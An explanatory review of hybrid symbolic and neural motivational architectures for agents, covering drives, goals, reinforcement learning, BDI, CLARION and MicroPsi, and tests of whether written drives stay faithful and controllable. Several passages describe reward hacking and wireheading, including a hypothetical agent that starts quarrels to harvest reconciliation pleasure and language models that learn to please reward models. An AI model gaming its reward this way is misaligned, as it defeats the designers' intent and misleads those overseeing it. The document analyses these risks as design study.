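# Hybrid symbolic and neural architectures for agent motivation: how drives are specified and whether they stay interpretable

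## Drives, goals, affect and what it means to interpret them

The motivational architecture of an artificial agent is the part of its design that determines what the agent pursues and how urgently. In a hybrid architecture, designers write some of this part as explicit variables, rules or goals, and training supplies the rest, usually in a neural network. Researchers in cognitive science and robotics have worked on such hybrids for decades, and more recently they have begun to build them around large language models. Written motives are attractive because people should be able to read them, use them to predict what the agent will do, and change them. It is much less obvious that people can still do this when a learned component comes between the written motive and the behaviour.

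### One robot, three claims on its time

Suppose a household robot's battery is at 20 per cent, eight objects are lying on the living-room floor, and someone in the kitchen has just asked for the parcel by the front door.

Battery charge is an example of a *need*, a quantity that the designers build the agent to keep near a target value or within a range. The target value, say 80 per cent, is called the *set point*. Needs don't have to be bodily. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026), a design proposal with no implementation yet, describes a chatbot with needs such as competence, affiliation and legitimacy. The chatbot is meant to keep each need within an acceptable range rather than maximise it.

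A *drive* is a number that measures how strongly a need or other purpose pushes the agent to act now (part of the literature calls it an urge). Suppose the designers set the energy drive to the shortfall in charge, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The tidiness drive is the number of objects on the floor divided by twenty, here 0.40, and each open user request gets a fixed 0.50. Energy has the highest value, so the robot adopts a *goal*, an explicit description of a state to bring about, here "robot on the dock, battery at 80 per cent". One goal can serve several drives. For example, if the dock is by the front door, "on the dock with the parcel in the tray" serves two.

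Robots can work without numerical drives. Behaviour-based robots couple their sensors fairly directly to their motors. In *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, Yang (2023) lists battery charging and obstacle avoidance among their top-priority basic behaviours and reports that most of these systems settle conflicts by a built-in order. If charging came first, the household robot would leave for the dock at 79 per cent charge while the user waited, unless somebody added a threshold by hand. Drives let the ranking change with the circumstances. At 40 per cent charge, the energy drive is only 0.40, so the parcel comes first.

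*Affect* means an emotion-like internal state that evaluates situations or changes how the agent thinks and acts. The term describes a function and does not imply that the robot feels anything. For example, a draining battery might raise a variable called arousal, and high arousal might make the robot plan fewer steps ahead and skip its double checks. Arousal is then a *modulator*, because it changes how the robot acts but not what it pursues.

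The last part is the *policy*, which maps situations to actions. In a modern robot, this is often a neural network that turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands. Nobody wrote the steps that lead from "on the dock" to a turn of the left wheel, so a person reading the design can no longer follow it from about this point.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), uses almost the same robot as an example. It has to choose between entering another room to look for trash and heading back to its charger.

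The total over time matters more than the next reward, so many algorithms estimate a *value function*, the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from a given state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it in a form equivalent to this:

V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here π is the policy, E_π is the average over what may happen under that policy, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Murphy shows the effect on a five-cell corridor with a reward at one end. When γ is 0, the agent has a reason to move towards the reward only when it is in the next cell. When γ is 1, an agent in the middle has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can always get to the reward eventually. At 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest path. The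 designers pick γ, and a household robot with a very low γ would keep collecting socks until its battery ran out. A *critic* is a learned component that predicts how good or bad the future will be by the agent's own measure.

An *intrinsic reward* is a learning signal computed from the agent's own state or progress rather than from success at an assigned task. Murphy's standard example is the exploration bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state. Designers can also base an intrinsic reward on needs, for example by rewarding the agent whenever it closes the gap between its battery level and the set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning uses this idea.

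Extra rewards can lead to *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward by behaviour the designer did not want. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely instead of playing the match. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward hacking in language models that learn in training to please the reward model or the human raters instead of doing the task. *Wireheading* is changing the signal that indicates satisfaction without bringing about what it was meant to indicate, as when the robot tapes over the camera that counts objects on the floor.

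*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward term gives the policy another term to exploit, and a design that turns five or six needs into rewards adds five or six of them. Murphy reports a 1999 proof that one form of bonus avoids this problem. Let Φ be any fixed score for states, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Whatever the footballer gains by touching the ball, it then loses by letting go. The bonuses add up to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Designers who add needs usually want the best policy to change, though, so the guarantee is of limited use to them.

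A *pure reward-learning agent* learns its behaviour from a reward signal and has no explicit drives or goals. A robot of this kind could be trained for the same house over thousands of simulated evenings, with a reward for the parcel, a small one for each object off the floor and a heavy penalty for a flat battery. With its battery at 20 per cent, it would probably drive to the dock too. But the designers' reward values are in the training program, and after training no variable in the robot is labelled "energy". According to the "reward hypothesis", everything people mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Murphy thinks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if it is true, the hypothesis is about what rewards can express and does not help anyone find the goal in a trained network.

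### Where the written part and the learned part join

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers 84 cognitive architectures, which are general blueprints for a mind in software. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe symbolic systems as representing concepts with symbols that explicit rules manipulate. They say network-based systems lose this transparency because their knowledge is spread over many connections. Hybrids were the most common type, but researchers disagree on where symbolic ends and sub-symbolic begins. Some architectures treat numbers as symbolic and others don't, and designers labeled only 34 of the 84 architectures themselves. Kotseruba and Tsotsos classify numeric data as sub-symbolic, so the energy drive would be sub-symbolic too.

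For questions about motives, it makes more sense to call *symbolic* any variable, rule or sentence whose stated meaning a person can look up, even if it is a number, and *neural* whatever training has put into a network's weights. A symbol must also refer to something, and *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) defines it as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. The *grounding* of a variable named "tidiness" is its link to the actual floor. If the camera cannot see under the sofa, the grounding is poor, even if the name is clear.

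Designers have joined the two in several places:

- Written drives with a learned policy. The designers define energy and tidiness, and training finds behaviour that satisfies them.
- Learned drives with written goals. A network works out how strongly each motive presses, and the agent picks from an explicit list of goals. CLARION, a cognitive architecture by Ron Sun, is of this type.
- Written goals with a learned reasoner. The goal stands in words, "parcel in the kitchen", and a language model works out the steps.
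- Fixed drives with a learned critic. The designers fix what counts as good or bad for the agent, and a network learns to see it coming.

Where to look for problems in a hybrid agent depends on where its symbolic and neural parts meet. A learned policy can ignore a drive even when the drive is well defined. When the drives themselves are learned, anyone can read which goal the agent chose, but the reason it chose that goal over the others is hard to recover from the network's weights.

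### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The symbolic precursor of these designs is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planning agents. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) applied the model to an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. Beliefs are the system's information about the world, desires are its objectives, which may conflict, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff needed intentions because the aircraft keep moving while the system calculates, so it can't recalculate the best action at every moment. But if it never reconsidered, it would follow a plan even after the wind had changed. An intention lets the system keep to a plan until something significant happens.

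Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe the belief-desire-intention cycle in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. A belief revision function reconciles each new sensor reading with the agent's existing beliefs. An option generation function then produces desires from those beliefs and the agent's current intentions. A filter keeps the desires that look achievable, which become intentions, and mostly prewritten plans turn these into actions. If the household robot ran on this cycle, someone who met it in the hall could trace its movement back through an intention and a desire to a belief about a parcel.

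The trace doesn't show how strong a desire is. Rao and Georgeff start from decision trees in which every path has a payoff, but their logic reduces the payoffs to whether or not the system desires something. It therefore treats a battery five points short the same as one sixty points short. Later systems restore some of this information. *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, by Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, adds a planner to X-BDI, a model in which each desire has written preconditions and a priority value. The robot's desire could read "be charged, if the battery is below 30 per cent, priority 9". But somebody has to choose the 30 and the 9, and the model has no rule that raises the priority as the battery drains. Mikeda and Goertzel make the more general criticism that BDI has no account of where desires come from, how they change in strength, or how the agent's manner of thinking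 shifts with context. Needs, drives and modulators are meant to provide that account.

Researchers have mostly applied machine learning to parts of the BDI cycle other than desires. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning, or both. They count six papers on representing desires in their text but list fifteen in their table. They found none on option generation, the step where desires arise, and suspect this is because people don't trust learned models with a step that needs checking.

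In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of opinion on social media, a language model reads each simulated user's beliefs, picks motives from a list prepared for that type of user, and labels each motive's intensity on a five-level scale. The model sets both the origin and the strength of each desire, and the only account of how it did so is the text it produces. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a stricter division of labour, in which the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules control how these are adopted, monitored and revised. Such rules can block a bad goal, but they don't explain why the model proposed it.

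### Three tests for a written drive

A drive is *readable* if a person can tell what it means from its definition. It is *faithful* if its causal effect on behaviour matches that definition, and *controllable* if a person can edit it and the edit changes behaviour as predicted, with little other effect.

The robot's energy drive is readable because it is a single subtraction. To test whether it is faithful, an engineer could feed the robot a false battery reading of 40 per cent, change nothing else, and see whether it now fetches the parcel first. To test controllability, the engineer could lower the set point from 80 to 60. At 20 per cent charge, the drive would then fall from 0.60 to 0.40, below the parcel's 0.50, so the robot should fetch the parcel first and otherwise behave as before.

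The tidiness drive is defined just as clearly, and the policy network receives it as an input. But the network trained in homes where people praised the robot for tidying while they watched, and it learned to tidy whenever someone is in the room. Rooms tend to get messy when people are in them, so the robot's status screen looks right, with the drive going up and the robot tidying. The robot still tidies when the drive is set to zero and a person is in the room, so the drive is readable but is the wrong explanation of the behaviour.

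*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing models, but the distinction also applies to agent motivation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the interpretation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

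They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the system works. Users would like the tidiness display too, but neither user satisfaction nor user performance can establish that an explanation is faithful.

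Plausible explanations may well be faithful more often than implausible ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by activation patching, which swaps a network's internal activations between runs to see which ones affect the output, and had GPT-4o rate plausibility. It found a positive correlation between the two scores but urges caution because the sample was small. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about one drive in one robot. Checking whether an explanation of that drive is faithful requires intervening on the drive and observing how the robot's behavior changes.

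A drive written into the architecture still has to be tested for interpretability, even though nobody has to construct an explanation after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, the weights that show which words a network draws on, which some researchers took for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. Silver and Mitchell give a more theoretical reason for caution. They see symbols as characterising the neural processes that do the thinking, rather than as the building blocks of thought, though symbols can also guide reasoning and learning. A named motive in an agent built on those lines might steer the network, or it might only describe the network, possibly incorrectly.

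Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop judging explanations as pass or fail, because every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find a counterexample. They ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. For example, the energy drive might closely govern the robot's behaviour below 30 per cent charge and hardly affect it above 60, and an owner who knew this could still use the drive to explain what the robot does.

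Controllability can fail even when a drive is faithful. Suppose the energy shortfall also raises the arousal variable. Someone raises the set point to 95 per cent, and the robot charges more often, as the definition predicts. But its arousal also stays high for most of the day, so it plans less carefully and knocks over a lamp on the way to the dock.

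## CLARION: neural drives that choose symbolic goals

Since the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun has developed CLARION as a model of the human mind with learned drives and written goals. His group uses it mainly to explain psychology experiments, so most of the evidence about its drives comes from comparing simulated people with real people.

### One cycle through four subsystems

*Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) divides CLARION into four subsystems. The motivational subsystem holds the drives and goals. The metacognitive subsystem regulates the others, partly by selecting the goal. The action-centred subsystem chooses what to do, and the non-action-centred subsystem stores facts and reasons with them. Each subsystem has an explicit level, made of concepts and rules, and an implicit level, made of small neural networks that represent intuition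 and habit.

If the household robot ran on CLARION, the low battery and the request for the parcel would first raise two drives, one for energy and one for company. The metacognitive subsystem would compare the available goals by how well each serves those drives and pick one, such as docking. The action-centred subsystem would then receive the goal and the camera image. Its network gives every possible action a value, while its rules propose actions in the form "in this state, with this goal, do this". The robot follows either the network's proposal or the rules' proposal, chosen at random with odds that the metacognitive subsystem can adjust. After the robot acts, the metacognitive subsystem scores how far the new state satisfies the goal and the drives, and the network learns from that score.

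In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of technical slides, Wilson, Helie and Sun explain why an agent's reward has to come from inside the agent. After each action, the world changes to a new state but provides no numerical reward, so something in the agent must judge whether that state is better. CLARION can do this with a network or with a few written rules. Either way, the result is an intrinsic reward based on the same drives used to choose the goal.

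### The drives and the case for making them implicit

*Motivation, Microdrives and Microgoals in Mockingbird* (Lynch, 2014) lists CLARION's 17 built-in "primary" drives in two groups. The low-level drives are physiological: food, water, sleep, reproduction, avoiding physical danger and avoiding unpleasant stimuli. The high-level drives are social: affiliation and belongingness, dominance and power, recognition and achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (being like others), fairness, honor, nurturance, conservation and curiosity. The builder of each model decides which drives matter in it.

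An agent can also acquire "derived" drives while it satisfies the primary ones, either through conditioning or from instructions. For example, conditioning might give an agent that keeps finding food near one person a drive to stay near that person.

Sun's 2009 paper *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* hypothesises that a full model of the mind needs both implicit drives and explicit goals. The slides give several reasons. Many drives can be active at once, but an agent pursues one goal at a time. Drives are diffuse and largely hard-wired, whereas goals are specific and the agent can form new ones. People have little access to the process that produces their desires, even when they can say exactly what they are trying to do.

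Lynch writes that drives in CLARION are not generally "cognitively available", meaning open to direct conscious examination. This limits what the agent can know of itself, but an engineer who has the program can print every drive strength at every step. The psychological case for implicit drives therefore doesn't imply that outsiders can't read them. Whether they can depends on how the modellers build the drives.

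### From stimulus and deficit to a goal

The slides give this general form for the strength of a drive d:

ds_d = gain_d × stimulus_d × deficit_d + baseline_d

The *stimulus* is how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The *deficit* is how far the agent falls short of what it needs, or how sensitive it is to that need by disposition. The *gain* scales the product of the two, and the *baseline* is the drive's strength when that product is zero. Because the equation multiplies stimulus by deficit, an opportunity to satisfy a drive strengthens it, so the same shortage of food produces a stronger drive when food is in sight. The sample equation for food has an extra term, 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit), which gives a hungry agent some drive for food even when none is nearby.

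The equation has changed over the years. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012) builds the gain from three separate parameters. *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) leaves out gain and baseline and multiplies stimulus by deficit.

Each goal g then gets a strength of its own, which adds up the support from all the drives:

gs_g = Σ_d relevance_(s,d→g) × ds_d

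Relevance is a measure of how well goal g would serve drive d in situation s. The metacognitive subsystem doesn't simply take the strongest goal. It usually draws one at random from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of goal g is

p(g) = exp(gs_g / τ) / Σ_k exp(gs_k / τ)

The temperature τ controls the randomness. When τ is close to zero, the strongest goal nearly always wins.

This example works through the household robot's choice between docking and fetching the parcel. The gains and the baseline come from the sample equations in the slides, and the other numbers are invented. The energy deficit is 0.6 and the visible dock provides a stimulus of 0.8, so the energy drive (CLARION's food drive) has a strength of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.456. The affiliation deficit is also 0.6 and the user's request provides a stimulus of 0.9, so the affiliation drive has a strength of 0.50 ×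 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.20 = 0.470. Docking has a relevance of 1 to energy and 0.2 to affiliation, because the robot can't keep the user company with a flat battery. Fetching the parcel has a relevance of 1 to affiliation and 0 to energy. An engineer now raises the affiliation gain from 0.50 to 0.80.

| | Affiliation gain 0.50 | Affiliation gain 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy drive | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Affiliation drive | 0.470 | 0.632 |
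| Strength of "be on the dock" | 0.550 | 0.582 |
| Strength of "parcel in the kitchen" | 0.470 | 0.632 |
| Chance of choosing the parcel (τ = 0.1) | 31% | 62% |

The edit reverses the ranking, which anyone with the numbers could have predicted before switching the robot on, but how much the behaviour changes depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.01, the edit takes the robot from almost never choosing the parcel to choosing it more than 99 per cent of the time.

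In the first column, affiliation is already the stronger drive, but docking is the stronger goal because both drives support it. A person who watched only the drive levels would predict the wrong goal. Under CLARION's simpler "winner-take-all" rule, which serves only the strongest drive, the robot would have gone for the parcel from the start, but the slides describe the sum as preferable. They also suggest calculating relevance from how well each goal has served each drive in the past. The relevance weights would then also come from experience, and an engineer would have to look them up before predicting the robot's goal.

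### Simulated people under pressure

*The Effects of Performance Motivation* (Brooks, Wilson and Sun, 2012) simulates a 1989 experiment in which people played air traffic controllers. Players earned 50 points for each landing and lost 100 for each crash. The experimenters told one group to do their best and gave another a target of 2,200 points, which they expected only one player in ten to reach. The players in this part of the experiment had practised the keystrokes but had not learned the landing rules. Among both high-ability and low-ability players, those given the target landed fewer planes.

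Brooks and colleagues' explanation is that the target makes novices think explicitly about something they would learn better through practice. In CLARION's terms, the target is a stimulus that raises the achievement drive in confident people and an avoidance drive, which amounts to anxiety, in people who doubt themselves. The anxiety then shifts decisions from the networks to the rules.

Brooks and colleagues give the drive equation, but they set its supposed result by hand instead of having the program compute it. The agents had a 20 per cent chance of using the explicit level when there was a target and a 5 per cent chance when there was none. The learning signal came from the task's scoring and a bonus for moving planes closer to the runway, not from drives. In both ability groups, simulated controllers with a target landed fewer planes than those without one. The match with the original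 study is only qualitative, because its data are no longer available. The agents also learned more slowly than people in the early trials and reached human-like totals only with extra training between trials. The simulation supports the claim that explicit thinking can hold back a novice, but it doesn't test the drive equation, because no drive varied.

*A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) computes a drive in its model of an experiment on social anxiety. The 127 participants saw a face for a fifth of a second, then an object, and had about half a second to call the object a gun or a tool. Those who expected to discuss their answers with the others in the room made more stereotyped errors, such as mistaking a tool for a gun after seeing a black face, than those who answered in private. Their estimated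 level of deliberate control was 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the private group.

The model uses one drive, "honor", meaning obedience to social norms. A small network computes the drive's strength, y, from the setting and the agent's predisposition to social anxiety, x, which runs from 0 to 5. Its output follows tanh(0.12x) in private and tanh(0.36x) in public. A second network converts y into the probability of using the explicit level, 0.58 + 0.2y − 0.38y². For an agent in the middle of the anxiety scale, the drive strength is 0.29 in private and 0.72 in public, which gives probabilities of using the explicit level of 0.61 and 0.53.

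Those are almost exactly the human figures, and the error rates are close too. The simulated agents mistook a tool for a gun 24.7 per cent of the time after a black face and 21.9 per cent after a white one, compared with 24 and 22 per cent for people. The close match is not very surprising, because much of the human data had gone into the model beforehand. Wilson and colleagues gave the two settings different curves because the experiment had found that an audience reduced control in anxious people. They also trained the response network on pairs of faces and objects, using rates taken from the estimated human bias.

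Gomez and Sun simulated two experiments on self-control. In the first, 141 people watched a video, some of them while ignoring words on the screen, and then took one of two memory tests. Those who had ignored the words scored lower on both tests, averaging 32.88 against 34.68 on one and 34.87 against 38.32 on the other. The simulation gave 31.8 against 35.1 and 33.5 against 38.0. In the model, ignoring the words satisfies the achievement drive, so the drive's deficit shrinks faster. The agent favours explicit control only while the drive strength multiplied by the expected satisfaction is above 0.16, the penalty set for using that control. As the drive weakens, the agent relies on habit and remembers less.

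Here a drive does produce the effect, but Gomez and Sun report that neither the human nor the simulated difference was statistically significant, so the drive may explain a difference that arose by chance. They treat the simulation as a preliminary exploration and did not attempt a quantitative fit.

Gomez and Sun's second simulation matches the human data much better. When people had only one digit to remember, their stated preferences predicted how many chocolates they picked, with a correlation of 0.60 in both the experiment and the simulation. When they had eight digits to remember, their implicit preferences predicted their picks instead, with a correlation of 0.45 in both. But Gomez and Sun set each group's level of explicit control directly, so the drives did not produce the difference between the groups. Dai, Sun and Bugrov (2022), in *A unified framework for interpreting a range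 of motivation-performance phenomena*, argue that simulations in a single architecture can reconcile seemingly inconsistent findings on motivation. That argument supports the drives only if they produce the simulated results.

Even a perfect match with human error rates would mostly be evidence about people. It would suggest that something in them rises and falls as the honor drive does. It wouldn't show that "honor" is the right explanation of the simulated agent, because the results would be the same if the modellers renamed the drive "fear of embarrassment" and kept its inputs and curves.

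### Reading, testing and editing a CLARION drive

CLARION is fairly easy to interpret. The drives have names, the goals are explicit, and the equation is short. Even the network behind the honor drive is easy to understand, because it has only two inputs and one output and anyone can plot it. The word "deficit" is harder to interpret because its meaning varies. For food it means a physical shortage, and in the anxiety study it means a personality trait. Gomez and Sun define it as a predisposition, but their deficit shrinks as the agent satisfies the drive. A reader who sees "deficit 0.6" has to find out which meaning applies. The action networks are harder still to interpret because, as Brooks and colleagues note, their hidden units are "generally not individually meaningful".

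The drive strengths are a faithful explanation of which goal is chosen, because they enter the sum that selects it. Whether the goal explains the action depends on training. The action network normally receives the goal as one input among others and may learn to give it little weight. In the air traffic simulation, the network had 66 inputs covering planes, runways and weather, but the assigned target was not among them. That network made at least 80 per cent of the decisions. The target therefore modulated how the agents decided without giving them something to aim for. Researchers could test the goal's influence directly by holding the situation fixed, changing the goal, and counting how often the chosen action changes.

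Sun's group tested the effect of changing gains in a simulated world where up to 120 agents search a grid for food and may put some of it into a common store. Each agent had drives for food, reproduction and honor, and the researchers set the gains to 0.5 or 1.0 in different combinations. As expected, agents with a higher food gain generally lived longer, and halving the honor gain helped agents survive when food was plentiful. When food was scarce, the gains made little difference because every agent had to concentrate on food anyway.

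Lynch planned to use thresholds in a similar way in Mockingbird, a music agent that improvises alongside a human player. It has one drive towards tension and another towards relaxation, and each can trigger a new goal when it crosses its threshold. The paper is a progress report without results. The two thresholds are explicit numbers, but Lynch still seems to have mixed them up. Lynch predicts that a low threshold for tension and a high one for relaxation will make the playing more aggressive, "as with the above settings", but the settings above are 0.8 for tension and 0.3 for relaxation.

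The bigger obstacle to control is that a single CLARION drive helps choose the goal, feeds into the reward, and can set how much the agent relies on its rules. Suppose an engineer strengthens the honor drive so that an agent will respect social norms more. In the anxiety model, raising the drive from 0.29 to 0.72 also cuts explicit control from 0.61 to 0.53, and the agent makes more stereotyped errors. The engineer could foresee this because the curve relating drive strength to control is written down. The action network's behavior is harder to foresee, because the network learned which actions were rewarded under the old drives and needs new experience to adjust.

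### Handing the implicit level to a language model

Sun regards CLARION's small networks as a serious limitation. They hold too little implicit knowledge for real-world tasks, and the architecture can't converse. Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that language models correspond well to human intuition and instinct, but that people also have explicit processes.

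Sun (2024) turns this into a design in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* Sun considers five roles for language models in CLARION, from handling perception to taking over every implicit process, and prefers the last. The explicit level would prompt the models, check and correct their answers, and overrule them when necessary. CLARION would keep its drives and goals, which Sun expects to make the system's behaviour more consistent, easier for people to understand and closer to human values. The paper has no experiment on motivation, and its one demonstration is a puzzle about planting four trees at equal distances from each other. A language model solved it after it was also told that the solution was simple and asked to give it in under 30 words.

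Sun's 2025 paper develops the proposal into a new version of CLARION. In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun work on extracting explicit rules from the language models, which could make some of the implicit level readable again.

A language model could judge a drive's stimulus far better than a network with two inputs. For example, it might recognise from an offhand remark that a visitor is lonely. But no one could plot how it arrived at a stimulus value such as 0.9. The gain, the baseline and the goal would still be visible, and an engineer could log the stimulus values and vary one detail of the scene at a time to see which details change them.

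The proposal also lets language models take over the implicit steps that lead from drives to goals and actions, and these models have tendencies from their training. If the model tends to comply with whoever is talking, the robot may go to get the parcel even when the goal in its prompt is to dock.

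## MicroPsi, OpenPsi and MetaMo: needs that set the style of thinking

In CLARION's model of social anxiety, one drive changed how much the agent relied on explicit rules. Effects of this kind are central to psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory of the mind. In this theory, needs determine what a person pursues, and together they also set how quickly, carefully and broadly the person thinks. *PSI* (2013) presents the theory as a formal architecture with five basic human needs.

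In 2003, Joscha Bach began implementing Psi theory in software called MicroPsi. Ben Goertzel and colleagues then built OpenPsi, followed by a more abstract framework called MetaMo and, in 2026, a design for conversational agents. The earlier systems ran in simulated worlds, but most of the 2026 design has not been implemented, so there is less evidence for the newer designs.

### Leaking tanks

Each need in MicroPsi has a level that falls over time. Satisfying events, such as a meal or praise, raise it, and events such as an injury or a failed task lower it. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* divides needs into physiological ones (such as food, water and avoiding injury), social ones (affiliation and conformity to internalised norms) and cognitive ones (competence, uncertainty reduction and aesthetics). Survival is not a separate need, but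 an agent that looks after its food, water and body tends to survive anyway.

The drive is the distance between a need's current level and its set point. Each need also has four parameters. *Weight* is its importance relative to other needs, *gain* is how much satisfaction a good event adds, *loss* is how much a bad event removes, and *decay* is how fast the level falls on its own.

Pleasure and displeasure come from changes in a need's level of satisfaction. If the household robot has a need for affiliation and being thanked raises the level from 0.5 to 0.7, it gets a pleasure signal. If the level stays at 0.8 all day, it gets none. When a pleasure signal arrives, MicroPsi links the drive to the current situation, which becomes a goal the next time that drive is strong. Displeasure marks a situation as one to avoid. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) describes how learning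 also works backwards through the agent's record of recent events, so that the situations leading up to a goal become a plan.

The designers therefore specify the needs, and the agent learns its goals from experience. A robot that found its dock beside an umbrella stand might associate "energy" with the dock, the stand or that whole corner of the hall. In principle, an engineer can check which, because MicroPsi keeps its knowledge in a network that can contain both ordinary artificial neurons and nodes for concepts, with labelled links such as "has part" and "leads to". A drive sends activation along these links, which brings relevant memories and objects to the agent's attention.

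The agent chooses between goals by considering how strong each drive is, whether it has an opportunity to satisfy that drive, and how likely it is to succeed. A new goal must also exceed the current one by a margin called the selection threshold, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth. Suppose the robot is on its way to the dock with an energy drive of 0.45 when a request raises its affiliation drive to 0.50. It keeps going if the threshold is 0.10 but turns round if the threshold is 0.02.

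Rewarding changes rather than levels makes reward hacking possible. Suppose pleasure is the gain times the rise, and displeasure is the loss times the fall. If gain and loss are equal, a drop followed by an equal recovery adds up to zero. But Bach's recipe for an extraverted agent combines strong gains on affiliation with weak losses. With a gain of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, a quarrel that lowers affiliation by 0.3 produces 0.09 of displeasure, and making up afterwards produces 0.27 of pleasure. An agent that discovered this would have a reason to start quarrels, because each one followed by a reconciliation yields a net 0.18 of pleasure.

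### Personality as a set of parameters

Bach's extravert is part of a proposal to express the Big Five personality traits as settings of weight, gain, loss and decay. A neurotic agent has high loss and decay on competence and certainty, so failures sharply lower its confidence and it constantly has to restore it. An open agent also has high decay on both, but a high gain from satisfying them, so it keeps looking for new things to learn. An agreeable agent loses a lot of affiliation from negative social signals and gains little from being competent, so it loses more than it gains from arguments.

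If this works, engineers would have an unusually convenient way to change an agent's character by editing a few numbers. The effects of these numbers also depend on each other. In the recipes, raising the decay on competence and certainty pushes the agent towards openness or neuroticism, depending on its existing gain and loss.

Bach calls choosing the settings straightforward, but gives no measurements of agents with these personalities. At the time, the model ran only in simple multi-agent simulations, and Bach was still designing problem-solving tasks to compare agents with people. The settings have also changed. Conscientiousness originally meant strong losses and weak gains on competence and certainty. In the 2016 slides, it means a high loss on competence and a high selection threshold. Both versions sound reasonable, and choosing between them would require data on behaviour.

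### Modulators, and emotions without labels

The modulators in Bach's slides include arousal, the selection threshold, the resolution level and the securing rate. The resolution level is how much detail the agent considers, and MicroPsi implements it as how widely activation spreads through its network. The securing rate is how often the agent checks its surroundings.

The agent calculates its modulators from its needs. Arousal, for example, increases with the strength of all the drives and with their urgency, which is higher when less time remains to act on them. Later versions of MicroPsi combine the drives so that each additional one adds less than its full strength. With a maximum of 1, drives of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to 0.6 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.76.

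Every drive feeds into arousal, so editing any one need can cause the kind of side effect that made the household robot knock over a lamp.

MicroPsi has no variable called "anger". An emotion is a pattern in the modulators, usually combined with something the pattern is about. The slides contrast this with models that list emotions and the events that trigger them. They give these examples:

| Emotion | Situation | Modulators and tendencies |
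|---|---|---|
| Fear | The agent expects something bad | Negative valence, arousal |
| Anxiety | The agent is uncertain and has low competence | Negative valence, arousal, frequent background checks |
| Anger | An obstacle, usually another agent, has blocked an active goal | Negative valence, arousal, low resolution, high selection threshold |
| Sadness | Every known way to an active goal is blocked, with no obstacle to act against | Negative valence, low arousal, stronger need for affiliation |
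| Joy | The agent is satisfying a need | Strong reward, high arousal |
| Bliss | The agent is satisfying a need, usually a cognitive one | Strong reward, low arousal |

*Valence* is how good or bad the current situation is for the agent. The word "anger" is a person's summary of this state, while the modulators are what affect the agent's behavior. An engineer can therefore test whether an explanation based on the modulators is faithful, for example by setting resolution to a low value and checking whether the agent plans more crudely.

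The modulators alone don't always identify the emotion, though. Fear and anger both involve negative valence and arousal, and the best way to tell them apart is to check whether the agent expects harm or has met an obstacle. Emotions also change what the agent pursues as well as how it acts. Sadness increases the need for affiliation, so the agent looks for support, and anger shifts the agent from its original goal to punishing the obstacle. Even the selection threshold, a modulator, determined whether the household robot went to the dock or turned back.

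### What OpenPsi's simulations found

Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, turned part of Psi theory into a computational model, borrowing some techniques from MicroPsi. In their simulations, emotions emerged from the interaction between the agents and their environment. They also looked for the stages of an emotional episode predicted by the psychologist Marc Lewis's theory (trigger, self-amplification and stabilisation), and reported "hints of phase transitions" of this kind.

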